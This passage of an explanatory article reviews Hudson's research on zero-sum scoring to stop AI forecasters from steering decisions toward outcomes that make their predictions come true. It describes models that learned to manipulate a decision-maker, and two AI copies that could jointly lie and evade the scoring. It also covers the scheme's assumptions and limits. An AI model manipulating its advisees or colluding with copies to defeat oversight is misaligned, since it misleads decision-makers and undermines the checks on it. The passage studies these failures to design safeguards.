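In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and compared the two zero-sum versions with training that removed the steering term. Training a model against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the term, which makes sense because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Competition between models with slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and more completely than removing the term did, and it benefited the decision-maker more. Hudson suggests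 that small differences help because the more accurate forecaster has an incentive to get the disputed option chosen.

The results held when Hudson used averaged forecasts, a quadratic score, more than two forecasters, or models already trained on historical data. They also held when the decision-maker chose only among the better half of the options. But the decision-maker chose at random in every reported version, so the experiments don't directly test the main theorem, in which the decision-maker always takes the best option. The models also influenced only a simple formula, not a person.

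### What the contest assumes

*Beyond Self-Resolution* treats random choice, proxies and zero-sum scores as interchangeable ways of judging advice on an outcome that the advice doesn't distort.

That is reasonable for the theory in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), but each method requires something different from the decision-maker. A zero-sum contest also requires advisers who have the same information.

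Suppose the second adviser knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both projects, which always scores 0.5, and the company averages the two forecasts. If the first adviser is honest, the averages are 55% for A and 30% for B. The company funds A, and the first adviser wins by only 0.02. If the first adviser rates A at 5%, the average for A falls to 27.5%, the company funds B, and the first adviser wins by 0.32. The first adviser again gains by steering the company to the predictable failure, because the second adviser's score stays the same whichever project is funded. Hudson acknowledges this limit and names it as a subject for further work.

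Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an arrangement that allows for some differences in knowledge. One adviser recommends an option and earns a share of the result. A second, paid for accuracy, forecasts what will happen if the company follows the recommendation. Paying for accuracy is safe because the second adviser can't overrule the first, but someone must again put a value on the result.

Two copies of the same AI would have the same information, but they might also reason alike. If both falsely rate A at 5%, each has an expected score of zero, the same as if both were honest. The score discourages this shared lie only if a copy could gain by breaking it. A copy that predicts the other will do whatever it does would see no such chance, so the score wouldn't stop the pair from pursuing some other shared goal. Hudson's training treats the rival forecast as fixed and so doesn't reward coordination,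 but a more capable model might not reason that way. Using two different models makes coordination less likely, but it also raises the chance that one has information the other lacks.

An adviser may also prefer one option for reasons unrelated to the score, as a consultant who owns wind turbines would. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating such experts for decisions that go against their interests. However, Chen and colleagues point out that in Boutilier's model the decision doesn't affect the event the expert forecasts, so the model doesn't cover the choice between A and B.

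The options must also be specific. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecaster could predict that the diner won't enjoy a certain restaurant, and the diner might then order something cheap there and not enjoy it. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this. If the list is very long, the diner can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half would lead to the better meal, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 dishes. The diner could also ask a forecaster to guess the final choice, then make a single comparison between that dish and all the others.

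Finally, the forecasts must affect the outcome only through the choice. Suppose two newspapers compete under a zero-sum score to forecast the bank run from the first section, and depositors respond to the average of the two forecasts. If both announce 90%, both are right and each scores zero. If one switches to 0%, the average falls to 45% and the actual chance of a run falls to about 41.5%. Its forecast is then off by 41.5 points and its rival's by 48.5, so it wins by making its rival's forecast false, which a zero-sum score rewards as much as being right.
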